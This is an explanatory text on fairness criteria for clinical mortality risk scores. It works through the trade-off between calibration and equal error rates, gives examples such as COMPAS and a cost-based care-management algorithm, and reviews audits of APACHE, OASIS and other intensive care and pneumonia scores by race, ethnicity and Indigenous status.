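Suppose a rule flags every patient whose predicted risk reaches the cutoff. An auditor can calculate four rates in each group:

- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of survivors whom the rule flagged;
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of patients who died whom the rule did not flag;
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who died;
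- the selection rate, the share of all patients whom the rule flagged.

Each of the usual fairness criteria requires something to be equal across groups. Several have more than one name.

| Criterion | What must be the same in every group | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | The share of patients who die at each predicted risk, which should equal that risk | Absence of predictive bias |
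| Equal error rates | The FPR and the FNR | Error rate balance, equalised odds; "equal opportunity" if only the FNR must match |
| Equal PPV | The share of flagged patients who die | Predictive parity |
| Equal selection rates | The share of patients flagged | Statistical parity, demographic parity |

Equal selection rates make sense for some decisions, such as hiring, but are hard to justify for a severity score. If patients in one group are sicker, a useful score should flag a larger share of them. The other three criteria sound reasonable, but a score can rarely meet all three at once.

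### Why equal PPVs force unequal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that connects the error rates to the PPV and the base rate. Take a group of N patients with base rate p. The number who die is pN, and the rule flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every flagged patient who dies, (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged patients survive. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of survivors, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

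FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. Suppose 8% of patients die in one group and 12% in another, and a rule has a PPV of 50% and an FNR of 40% in both:

| Per 1,000 patients | 8% group | 12% group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 80 | 120 |
| Flagged, died | 48 | 72 |
| Flagged, survived | 48 | 72 |
| Survivors | 920 | 880 |
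| **FPR** | **5.2%** | **8.2%** |
| Selection rate | 9.6% | 14.4% |

A survivor in the 12% group was over one and a half times as likely to be flagged as a survivor in the other group. Lowering the 12% group's FPR to 5.2% would make either the PPV or the FNR unequal between the groups. If the PPV stayed at 50%, the FNR would have to rise to 62%, and the rule would miss most of the group's deaths. If the FNR stayed at 40%, the PPV would have to rise to 61%, and flagged patients in this group would be more likely to die than flagged patients in the other.

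Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the positive predictive values were equal. Both sets of figures were correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

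### The theorem about calibrated scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to a yes-or-no rule. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- the score is calibrated within each group;
- the patients who die have the same average predicted risk in both groups;
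- the patients who survive have the same average predicted risk in both groups.

By the theorem, a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data predict every outcome perfectly.

The proof needs little more than adding up. If a score is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group sum to its number of deaths. Let x be the average predicted risk of patients who survive and y the average for patients who die. Then

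(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Let x be the average predicted risk among survivors and y the average among patients who die. If the score is calibrated in both groups, x = 0.087 × (1 − y) in the group with 8% mortality and x = 0.136 × (1 − y) in the group with 12% mortality. The two groups can have the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that every patient who dies had a predicted risk of 100% and every survivor had 0%. If patients who die have an average predicted risk of 50% in both groups, survivors must average 4.3% in the first group and 6.8% in the second.

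Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result holds for probabilities from any source, including doctors' estimates.

The theorem leaves some room at a single cutoff, because it concerns average predicted risks, not error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates even when base rates differ. Suppose the data on the 12% group are good enough for a rule to catch 60% of its deaths while flagging only 5.2% of its survivors, as in the 8% group. The score then needs just two values in each group:

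| | 8% group | 12% group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of flagged patients (correct) | 50% | 61% |
| Predicted risk of all others (correct) | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| FNR at a cutoff of 50% | 40% | 40% |
| FPR at a cutoff of 50% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

This score is calibrated and has equal error rates across groups, but its PPVs differ. It also discards all distinctions among the flagged patients and among the unflagged ones. Reich and Vijaykumar give a method for finding the most accurate score of this kind. When applied to COMPAS, it removed the gap in error rates while preserving calibration. The method works for a chosen cutoff, requires informative data on both groups, and usually classifies some people differently from what the best estimate of their risk would suggest.

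### Unequal error rates without any mistake in the predictions

Equal base rates make it possible to meet every criterion, but they don't guarantee it. Groups A and C from the earlier examples have equal death rates and exactly correct predictions, and differ only in how their patients' risks are spread. At two different cutoffs, their error rates are:

| | Group A, cutoff 15% | Group C, cutoff 15% | Group A, cutoff 45% | Group C, cutoff 45% |
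|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 400 | 600 | 100 | 20 |
| PPV | 22.5% | 16% | 45% | 45% |
| FNR | 17% | 11% | 58% | 92% |
| FPR | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

At a cutoff of 15%, the rule misses a larger share of deaths in group A, and at 45% it misses a larger share in group C. An auditor who looked only at false negative rates would wrongly conclude that the score fails group A at the lower cutoff and group C at the higher one.

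Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, develop the main objection to judging a score by its error rates. They argue that fairness depends on whether patients at the margin, meaning those near the cutoff, face the same standard in every group. An error rate also includes patients far from the cutoff, so it mostly reflects how risk is distributed in the group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

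Error rates can therefore change for reasons unrelated to fair treatment. Suppose hospitals also admit 500 patients from the 12% group for monitoring after minor surgery. The rule flags none of them, and all survive. The group's FPR then falls from 8.2% to 5.2%, the same as in the 8% group, although nothing has changed for the original 1,000 patients.

Worse predictions can also lower an FPR. Using the Florida data, Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending, then made its predictions for Black defendants less accurate by replacing the predicted risks of high-risk and low-risk people with their average. The FPR for Black defendants fell to that of white defendants only when the AUROC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

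### Choosing between calibration and error rates

The case for calibration is clearest when a decision depends on the size of the predicted risk. Suppose a treatment does harm c to everyone who receives it and brings benefit b to patients who would otherwise die. For a patient with risk r, the expected gain is rb − c, which is positive when r is above c/b. If the benefit is five times the harm, doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 20%, whatever group they belong to.

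This rule leads to wrong treatment decisions when the score is miscalibrated. Group B in the earlier cohort included 300 patients with a true risk of 15% and a predicted risk of 20%. A rule that treats at 20% would give all of them a treatment that is likely to do more harm than good, while 300 equally ill patients in group A would correctly go untreated.

Comparing hospitals by SMR involves no cutoff. The ratio depends on the sum of the predicted risks, so calibration matters but false positive rates do not. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audits calibration for the related reason that decisions use the predicted value itself.

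*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines the drawbacks of equalizing error rates, using models of diabetes risk fitted to survey data on 18,000 American adults. Earlier research suggested that screening benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that left out race and ethnicity gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, too low for screening, but about 2% of Asian patients with that prediction had diabetes.

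Adding race and ethnicity fixed the calibration, but error rates still differed between groups. At the 1.5% cutoff, the rule missed 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Both rates could be 0.7% if doctors screened white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. Some white patients would then have a test that wasn't worthwhile, and some Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test. Screening 85% of each group would require similar cutoffs, about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, and would cause similar harm.

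This argument is strong, but it relies on two features of diabetes screening. The cutoff comes from weighing the test's benefits against its drawbacks, and anyone above the cutoff can have the test. Ventilator rationing may have neither feature. A hospital might set the cutoff by the number of free machines, and giving one to a patient means somebody else can't have it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cutoff may be wrong when resources are limited, when errors harm some people more than others, or when one person's treatment affects other people.

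When a fixed cutoff triggers an action, error rates show how often the rule's mistakes affect each group. Suppose the rule in the first example denied ventilators to flagged patients. Even with a calibrated score, among patients who would have survived with a ventilator, 5.2% in the 8% group and 8.2% in the 12% group would go without one. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that, among people who turn out not to have the predicted outcome, those in the higher-scoring group did nothing to warrant their higher scores. Chouldechova showed that when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average penalty for non-reoffenders differs between groups by the added penalty times the gap in FPRs.

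Which error rate matters depends on what happens to the patients who are flagged. An alarm brings them help, so an auditor should compare false negative rates, because the patients harmed are the ones the alarm misses. If the flag is instead used to ration care, flagged patients are denied help, and the auditor should compare false positive rates. Error rates are also a natural choice for SOFA and other scores that have official cutoffs but no predicted risk to calibrate.

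An audit of a cutoff should report both. If the error rates differ, the audit should next check calibration near the cutoff. Predictions that are too high or too low there need correcting. If they are accurate, the gap comes from the distribution of risk, and the remaining questions are where the cutoff should be and whether the decision should be based on a score at all. Neher and Wolfson similarly treat finding a difference in performance as a first step, because whether the difference is unfair depends on how people use the score and what happens to patients as a result.

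### Calibrated, but blind to who is sickest

A score can be well calibrated in every group and still be unfair, because it can ignore information that would distinguish the sickest members of a group from the healthiest.

Take group A again, and suppose the equation lacks the one measurement that separates the 600 healthiest patients from the 100 sickest. The best it can do is give all 700 their average risk:

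| Patients | Deaths | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 18 | 3% | 9% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 9% |
| 300 | 45 | 15% | 15% |

Of the 700 patients with a predicted risk of 9%, 63 (9%) die. The SMR is 1, the calibration intercept is 0, the slope is 1, and both points on the calibration curve lie on the diagonal. Yet the sickest patients now rank below the middle group, and the AUROC has fallen from 0.79 to 0.57. An alarm set at 15% would go off for all 300 patients in the middle group but for none of the 100 sickest.

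Someone could deliberately make a calibrated score discriminate by leaving out relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank that wanted to turn away Black applicants could base its risk estimates on postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area defaulted at the same rate, the estimates would be calibrated, but the bank would still refuse creditworthy Black applicants in high-risk areas. In a hospital, relevant information is more likely to be left out without anyone noticing.

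*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) notes that an auditor with only the scores and outcomes cannot rule this out. A low AUROC in one group is a warning sign, but group C's was only 0.68 even with perfect predictions. The direct check is to add other recorded patient information to the score and see whether it improves the predictions more in one group than in another.

### Calibrated to the wrong outcome

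A score can also predict an outcome accurately for every group even though that outcome is a poor stand-in for what matters. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the outcome it was built to predict, data that outside researchers rarely get.

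The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims and excluded race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted next year's medical costs and was close to calibrated for them, so an audit against costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

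The researchers then compared the score with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. These differences arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will rate Black patients as healthier than they are. The researchers suggest barriers to care, distrust and discrimination as possible causes of the lower spending.

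To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation counts every chronic condition equally and uses patients' actual health, which no algorithm knows in advance. A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in its top 3%:

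| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models were about equally good at finding expensive or ill patients, but changing the outcome they predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

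The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting an index of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the excess to 7,758, or by 84%. (Modenesi and colleagues have since re-examined a synthetic version of the hospital's data.)

Death is much easier to record than illness, so APACHE's outcome is less prone to this problem, but it can still occur. If one group's patients more often left hospital shortly before dying, a score could be calibrated for deaths in hospital and still understate that group's risk of dying within a month. Using the score to ration ventilators creates another mismatch, because the aim is to find the patients a ventilator would help most, and the risk of death is only a rough guide to that.

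### An audit of APACHE built on error rates

One of the first racial audits of intensive care scores used error rates instead of calibration. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (Allen, Mataraso and colleagues, 2020) compared a new machine learning model with three existing scores on 28,460 patients in MIMIC-III, about 82% of them white. The existing scores were APACHE, SAPS II and MEWS (the Modified Early Warning Score, a brief tool for spotting patients who are getting worse). The team tried to make their model fair by reweighting its training data so that race and death were unrelated within each age band.

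The study measured bias by the equal opportunity difference, the gap in false negative rates between white and nonwhite patients, because a missed warning can delay care.

| Score | Equal opportunity difference | P-value | AUROC, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| APACHE | 0.019 | 0.11 or 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAPS II | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.66 |
| MEWS | 0.074 | <0.001 | 0.58 |

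The study concluded that SAPS II and MEWS were biased and that APACHE and the new model were not. It gives APACHE's p-value as 0.11 in the abstract but 0.17 in the text. Most of the authors worked for Dascena, the company behind the new model.

The conclusion about APACHE is too favorable. With about 1,300 deaths among nonwhite patients, a rough 95% interval for APACHE's difference is −0.01 to 0.05. That range includes 0.038, the difference treated as bias in SAPS II, so the data don't show that APACHE was the fairer score.

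The verdict on SAPS II has a different weakness, which is that the two groups differed in their risk of death. About 34% of the white patients and 25% of the nonwhite patients died, and the nonwhite patients were several years younger on average. Groups that differ this much would probably have different FNRs even if every predicted risk were accurate. The study did not report calibration by group or which group had the higher FNR, so its results don't show whether any of the scores overestimated or underestimated risk for nonwhite patients. The scores also missed different shares of deaths overall, from 25% for the new model to 48% for MEWS, and the FNR gap between two groups can change with the cutoff, as it does for groups A and C.

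It is also unclear how far the results apply to APACHE as hospitals use it. The paper cites the 1985 article on APACHE II, not APACHE III, and its AUROC of 0.70 is far below the 0.90 from APACHE III's development study. The comparison put Black, Hispanic, Asian and other nonwhite patients in one category, where errors in opposite directions for different groups could cancel out.

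## What audits found by race, ethnicity and Indigenous status

Comparing observed with predicted deaths shows whether a score predicts too many or too few deaths for a group, which the false negative rates compared by Allen and colleagues do not show. A 1995 study made this comparison for APACHE III and found no racial difference. Later audits of APACHE IVa in American ICUs found that it predicts too many deaths for everyone, with a larger excess for Black patients than for white patients. There is much less evidence on Indigenous patients, and the findings are mixed.

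### APACHE III in 1995

*African-American and white patients admitted to the intensive care unit* (1995) compared 14,006 white and 2,450 Black admissions to 42 ICUs at 40 US hospitals. The Black patients were younger but sicker on average, and were more likely to arrive through the emergency department. They were less likely to have the chronic conditions that add points in APACHE III, but more likely to have diabetes, chronic kidney disease or severe difficulty with daily activities, which add no points for chronic illness.

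The study found no significant racial difference in the ratio of observed to predicted deaths. However, Black patients left the ICU slightly sooner than comparable white patients and used slightly fewer resources in their first week, a difference of 3–4%. According to the study, this could reflect undertreatment of Black patients or overtreatment of white patients.

The study appears to use the same patients as the 1991 paper that introduced APACHE III, which makes its finding on deaths less reassuring. Both papers describe 17,440 admissions to 40 hospitals, 26 selected at random and 14 that volunteered. An equation's predicted deaths roughly match the observed deaths in the patients it was fitted to. White patients made up 80% of these admissions, so their SMR was bound to be close to 1.

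Race was not an input to the equation, so fitting it did not force the SMR for Black patients to be close to 1, and the comparison is still somewhat informative. But Knaus's team estimated the weights for disease and prior location partly from these same patients. If the score's points overstated risk for a condition common among them, the weight for that condition could have offset some of the error. The result also doesn't show how the equation performed in other hospitals or in later years.

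The 1995 study's sample size also limited the gaps it could detect. If about 15% of the Black patients died, there were around 370 deaths in that group, enough to reliably detect a gap between the two SMRs only if it was at least perhaps 10–15%. Researchers later found a 12% gap in APACHE IVa, and the 1995 study might have missed one of that size.

### APACHE IVa and OASIS in 166,751 admissions

Sarkar and colleagues tested how well APACHE IVa predicted death in hospital for 122,919 admissions in eICU, and how well OASIS did for 43,832 in MIMIC-III. The group counts for MIMIC-III add up to nine fewer than that total. The researchers did not adjust for other differences between the groups, because clinicians don't make such adjustments when they use a score at the bedside.

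These are the results for APACHE IVa, with counts from the preprint by Sarkar and colleagues and rough 95% intervals from the formula given earlier:

| Group | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | SMR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15,299 | 1,813 | 1,219 | 0.67 (0.64–0.71) | 0.87 |
| Hispanic | 5,057 | 608 | 442 | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) | 0.89 |
| White | 100,694 | 11,456 | 8,732 | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) | 0.86 |
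| Asian | 1,869 | 220 | 169 | 0.77 (0.66–0.89) | 0.86 |

APACHE IVa predicted a slightly higher average risk of death for Black patients than for white patients (11.9% vs. 11.4%), but a smaller share of Black patients died (8.0% vs. 8.7%).

The equation predicted 594 more deaths among Black patients than occurred. Most of that excess, 431 deaths, would have remained if the equation had overestimated their risk only in the same proportion as it did for white patients. The other 163 predicted deaths, about one for every hundred Black patients, are the racial gap.

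The AUROCs differed significantly between groups (p = 0.016), but they did not reveal this gap in calibration. They were highest for Hispanic and Black patients, who had the lowest SMRs.

OASIS also over-predicted deaths in all four groups in MIMIC-III, though only slightly for Asian patients:

| Group | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | SMR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,853 | 657 | 443 | 0.67 (0.61–0.74) | 0.75 |
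| Hispanic | 1,784 | 210 | 134 | 0.64 (0.54–0.76) | 0.76 |
| White | 35,997 | 5,081 | 4,114 | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) | 0.76 |
| Asian | 1,189 | 165 | 156 | 0.95 (0.81–1.11) | 0.77 |

The AUROCs were nearly identical (p = 0.85), but the SMRs ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Black patients also died less often than white patients in the same SOFA score range.

The team sorted patients into five bands of predicted risk, from 0–5% to above 50%. In every ethnic group, the SMR for both APACHE IVa and OASIS rose towards 1 as predicted risk increased. The team describes this as better calibration among sicker patients. That is true of the ratio, but the scores did not necessarily overpredict fewer deaths per hundred patients.

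### How firm the differences are

For APACHE IVa, Sarkar and colleagues report a significant difference between only one pair of groups, Black and white patients. For OASIS, the SMRs for Black and Hispanic patients each differed significantly from both the white and the Asian SMRs. The p-values for all five differences were below 0.0001.

Those p-values deserve some caution. The team compared SMRs with a test designed for proportions, such as the share of patients who die. An SMR isn't a proportion, since it can exceed 1, and the test can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Dividing one SMR by the other and calculating a rough interval gives a more cautious result:

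| Comparison | Ratio of SMRs | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa, Black to white | 0.88 | 0.83–0.94 |
| APACHE IVa, Hispanic to white | 0.95 | 0.87–1.05 |
| OASIS, Black to white | 0.83 | 0.76–0.92 |
| OASIS, Hispanic to white | 0.79 | 0.66–0.94 |

The difference between Black and white patients is clear for both scores. For Hispanic patients, it is clear only for OASIS.

These intervals ignore the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital. If that correlation is 0.02 and each group is spread evenly over eICU's 208 hospitals, the interval for the ratio comparing Black and white patients under APACHE IVa widens to 0.79–0.99. That estimate is pessimistic because a hospital's quality affects both groups, so some of its effect cancels out of the ratio.

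The gap could also reflect differences between hospitals, if many of eICU's Black patients were in hospitals with unusually low death rates. The study can't rule this out because it did not compare groups within each eICU hospital. Hospital differences are less likely to be the whole explanation, because the gap for OASIS was at least as large in MIMIC-III, which covers a single hospital. However, OASIS is a different score, and it was tested there on an older set of patients.

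Another source of doubt is that 17% of episodes in eICU and 29% in MIMIC-III were excluded, for reasons including missing ethnicity and missing predictions. The researchers think it very unlikely that missing ethnicity data introduced a systematic bias. But patients without a recorded ethnicity may be unusual. In an audit of SOFA-2, Ellen and colleagues found that such patients died at nearly twice the overall rate.

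The "Asian" category also combines people of Indian, Filipino, Chinese and other backgrounds, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out in its SMR.

### Other scores in the same database

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, published a second set of SMRs from eICU. Their main purpose was to introduce GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that builds simple points-based scores from data. They built new scores from MIMIC-III and tested them in eICU against existing ones, by ethnicity and sex. The table shows the SMRs by ethnicity for the existing scores and for two of the new ones:

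| Score | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian | White | Black SMR ÷ white SMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IV | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| APACHE IVa | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| OASIS | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SAPS II | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| New score, 15 variables | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
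| New score, 40 variables | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

Because the patients come from the same database, this is a check on the earlier analysis, not an independent replication. The SMRs for APACHE IVa are higher than Sarkar and colleagues found (0.73 instead of 0.67 for Black patients, and 0.82 instead of 0.76 for white patients), presumably because the two teams selected patients differently. The ratio of the Black patients' SMR to the white patients' SMR is almost the same, at 0.89 here and 0.88 in the earlier analysis. The racial gap therefore seems less sensitive to patient selection than the overall level of over-prediction is.

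A score with a large overall error can still have a small racial gap. In every group, SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, but its SMRs for Black and white patients were 3% apart. APACHE IVa was much better calibrated overall but had a gap of 11%. None of these ratios has a published confidence interval, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

With OASIS, the SMR of Hispanic patients was about a fifth lower than that of white patients in MIMIC-III, but 8% higher in eICU. The MIMIC-III figure is based on 134 deaths in one Boston hospital, which is too little evidence to conclude that OASIS generally overestimates the risk of Hispanic patients. In both analyses of APACHE IVa, the SMR of Hispanic patients was about 5% below that of white patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

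Native American patients, whom the earlier audit left out, made up only 0.7% of the cohort. They had the lowest SMR under both APACHE IV and IVa, and the highest AUROC, 0.90 with either version. If about 80 of them died, their SMR of 0.70 under APACHE IVa has a rough interval of 0.57 to 0.88, which is good evidence that the score over-predicted their mortality. Their SMR was 0.86 times that of white patients, but the interval for this ratio, 0.69 to 1.07, includes 1, so the data do not establish that over-prediction was worse for Native American patients than for white patients.

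Zhu and colleagues also reported two measures that are misleading for identifying the worst-served group. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic for APACHE IVa was 502 for white patients, 168 for Black patients and 23 for Native American patients. These differences mostly reflect the number of patients in each group. The Brier score was slightly better for Black patients (0.061) than for white patients (0.064), even though the equation overestimated Black patients' risks by more.

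### American patients outside eICU and MIMIC-III

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. They selected the patients so that 90% had COVID-19. The outcome was death in the ICU or transfer to hospice. Using data from 12 Chicago-area hospitals, they fitted an equation that turns SOFA points into a predicted risk. They then adjusted it to the overall death rate at the other ten hospitals, in and around St. Louis, and tested it there.

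In the St. Louis hospitals, 12.0% of Black patients' episodes of life support ended in death or hospice, compared with a predicted 13.6%. For white patients, the observed figure was 14.5% and the predicted figure was 13.7%. The SMRs are 0.88 and 1.06, and their ratio is 0.83. Adding age to the equation raised the ratio to 0.88. Adding age also narrowed the gap in the Chicago hospitals, but did not close it.

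This agrees with the eICU result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54 in the St. Louis hospitals, so it barely separated patients who died from those who survived, and it gave every ethnic group nearly the same average risk. The raw death rates, 12.0% and 14.5%, also have a ratio of 0.83. The SOFA-only comparison therefore shows little beyond the lower death rate among Black patients on life support. The version with age is more informative, but it still predicted deaths poorly (AUROC 0.62).

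*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) examined seven scores that doctors use for pneumonia, including the Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65. The data came from 6,479 white and 1,780 Black adults in eight hospitals in Louisville, Kentucky. Only about a quarter of the patients needed intensive care. The median age was 61 for Black patients and 69 for white patients. Counting transfers to hospice as deaths, 5.6% of Black patients and 7.5% of white patients died.

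Six of the seven scores had similar AUROCs for predicting death in Black and white patients. For example, the Pneumonia Severity Index had an AUROC of 0.76 for Black patients and 0.79 for white patients, and CURB-65 had 0.74 and 0.73. The exception was the 2007 criteria from two American medical societies (ATS/IDSA), which had an AUROC of 0.87 for Black patients and 0.81 for white patients. All seven scores predicted direct admission to intensive care about equally well in both groups.

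The study concludes that Black race does not influence how well most of these scores predict death. That goes too far, because similar AUROCs can coexist with a clear gap in calibration, as they did in eICU. The closest thing to a check of calibration in the Louisville study is the death rate among patients whom each score classed as having severe pneumonia:

| Score | White patients who died | Black patients who died | P-value |
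|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia Severity Index | 11.1% | 9.1% | 0.09 |
| CURB-65 | 13.8% | 12.8% | 0.61 |
| CORB | 24.7% | 22.1% | 0.71 |
| ATS/IDSA 2007 criteria | 14.0% | 12.1% | 0.19 |
| SMART-COP | 18.3% | 16.9% | 0.64 |
| SCAP | 24.6% | 18.1% | 0.08 |
| REA-ICU | 11.4% | 8.4% | 0.02 |

Under all seven scores, Black patients classed as severe died less often than white patients with the same label. Only one difference was significant, and it might not remain significant after correction for testing seven scores. The agreement between scores is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share many inputs and all describe the same patients. Since "severe" covers a wide range of points, the white patients may also have been further above the cutoff. The table fits the pattern of over-prediction but can't confirm it. With 100 deaths among Black patients, the study was too small to detect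 a gap of about 12% reliably.

### Indigenous patients

The main evidence on Indigenous patients comes from Australian studies, one of which tested APACHE III. Hanson, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *The applicability of commonly used predictive scoring systems in Indigenous Australians*, compared 145 Indigenous and 297 non-Indigenous adults with sepsis in the only ICU in Far North Queensland. The Indigenous patients were younger (median age 53, compared with 65 for non-Indigenous patients) and more often had a history of kidney disease (39%, compared with 10%). Median APACHE III scores were almost the same, at 70 and 69. In the ICU, 17 Indigenous patients (12%) and 38 non-Indigenous patients (13%) died.

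APACHE III had an AUROC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.76–0.92) for Indigenous patients and 0.79 (0.71–0.87) for non-Indigenous patients, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.37). The five other scores in the study, including APACHE II, SAPS II and SOFA, showed no significant difference either. The researchers concluded that their results support using the scores in clinical trials and in ICUs with many Indigenous patients.

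With so few deaths, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in AUROC only if the gap was at least about 0.16, the difference between a good score and a mediocre one. The study did not test calibration. If it had, one group's SMR would have needed to be about 2.3 times the other's for the same chance of detection. In eICU, the SMR for white patients was only 1.13 times that for Black patients, and reliably detecting a gap that small takes about 1,000 deaths in each group. The study therefore rules out a drastic failure of ranking but provides almost no evidence on whether APACHE III's predicted risks are right for Indigenous Australians, which is what matters for comparing hospitals.

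*The outcome of critically ill Indigenous patients* (Ho, Finn and colleagues, 2006) used more data but tested the older APACHE II. It covered 16,757 patients treated in one Perth ICU between 1993 and 2003, of whom 1,076 were identified as Indigenous. Among emergency admissions, 22.7% of Indigenous and 19.2% of non-Indigenous patients died. APACHE II predicted more deaths than occurred in both groups. After adjustment for predicted risk, age, sex, source of admission and other factors, Indigenous status made no significant difference to survival.

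That adjustment weakens the result as a test of APACHE II. For example, the regression could correct for errors in how the score accounts for age, but a hospital using the published equation would not make that correction. The study's percentages imply around 190 deaths among Indigenous emergency patients, enough to detect a difference of about a fifth or a quarter between SMRs.

The study also used two versions of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to check APACHE II's predictions for Indigenous patients, and the conclusion depended on the version. The one that usually divides patients at fixed levels of risk showed statistically significant miscalibration (p < 0.001), while the one that uses groups of equal size did not (p = 0.067).

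Ho and colleagues also note that hospitals in Western Australia correctly identified only about 86% of Indigenous inpatients, so the comparison group probably included some Indigenous patients. They add that many Indigenous patients came from distant rural hospitals, and that treatment before they reached the ICU could have changed their first-day measurements and made their predicted risks inaccurate.

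A much larger study suggests that APACHE III might underestimate Indigenous Australians' risk of death. Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people*, linked 330,712 ICU admissions from 2017 to 2019, including 11,322 of Indigenous people, to the national register of deaths. The median APACHE III score was nearly the same in both groups, at 45 for Indigenous and 46 for non-Indigenous patients. Indigenous patients were about 15 years younger and had fewer points for age (a median of 5, compared with 13) but more for acute physiology (38, compared with 33).

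Crude death rates were similar too:

| | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median APACHE III predicted risk | 4.6% | 4.3% | |
| Died in hospital | 7.7% | 7.4% | 1.11 (1.01–1.22) |
| Died within 12 months | 15.8% | 15.7% | 1.24 (1.16–1.33) |

After adjustment for age, diagnosis, illness and socioeconomic status, Indigenous patients had 11% higher odds of dying in hospital and 24% higher odds of dying within a year.

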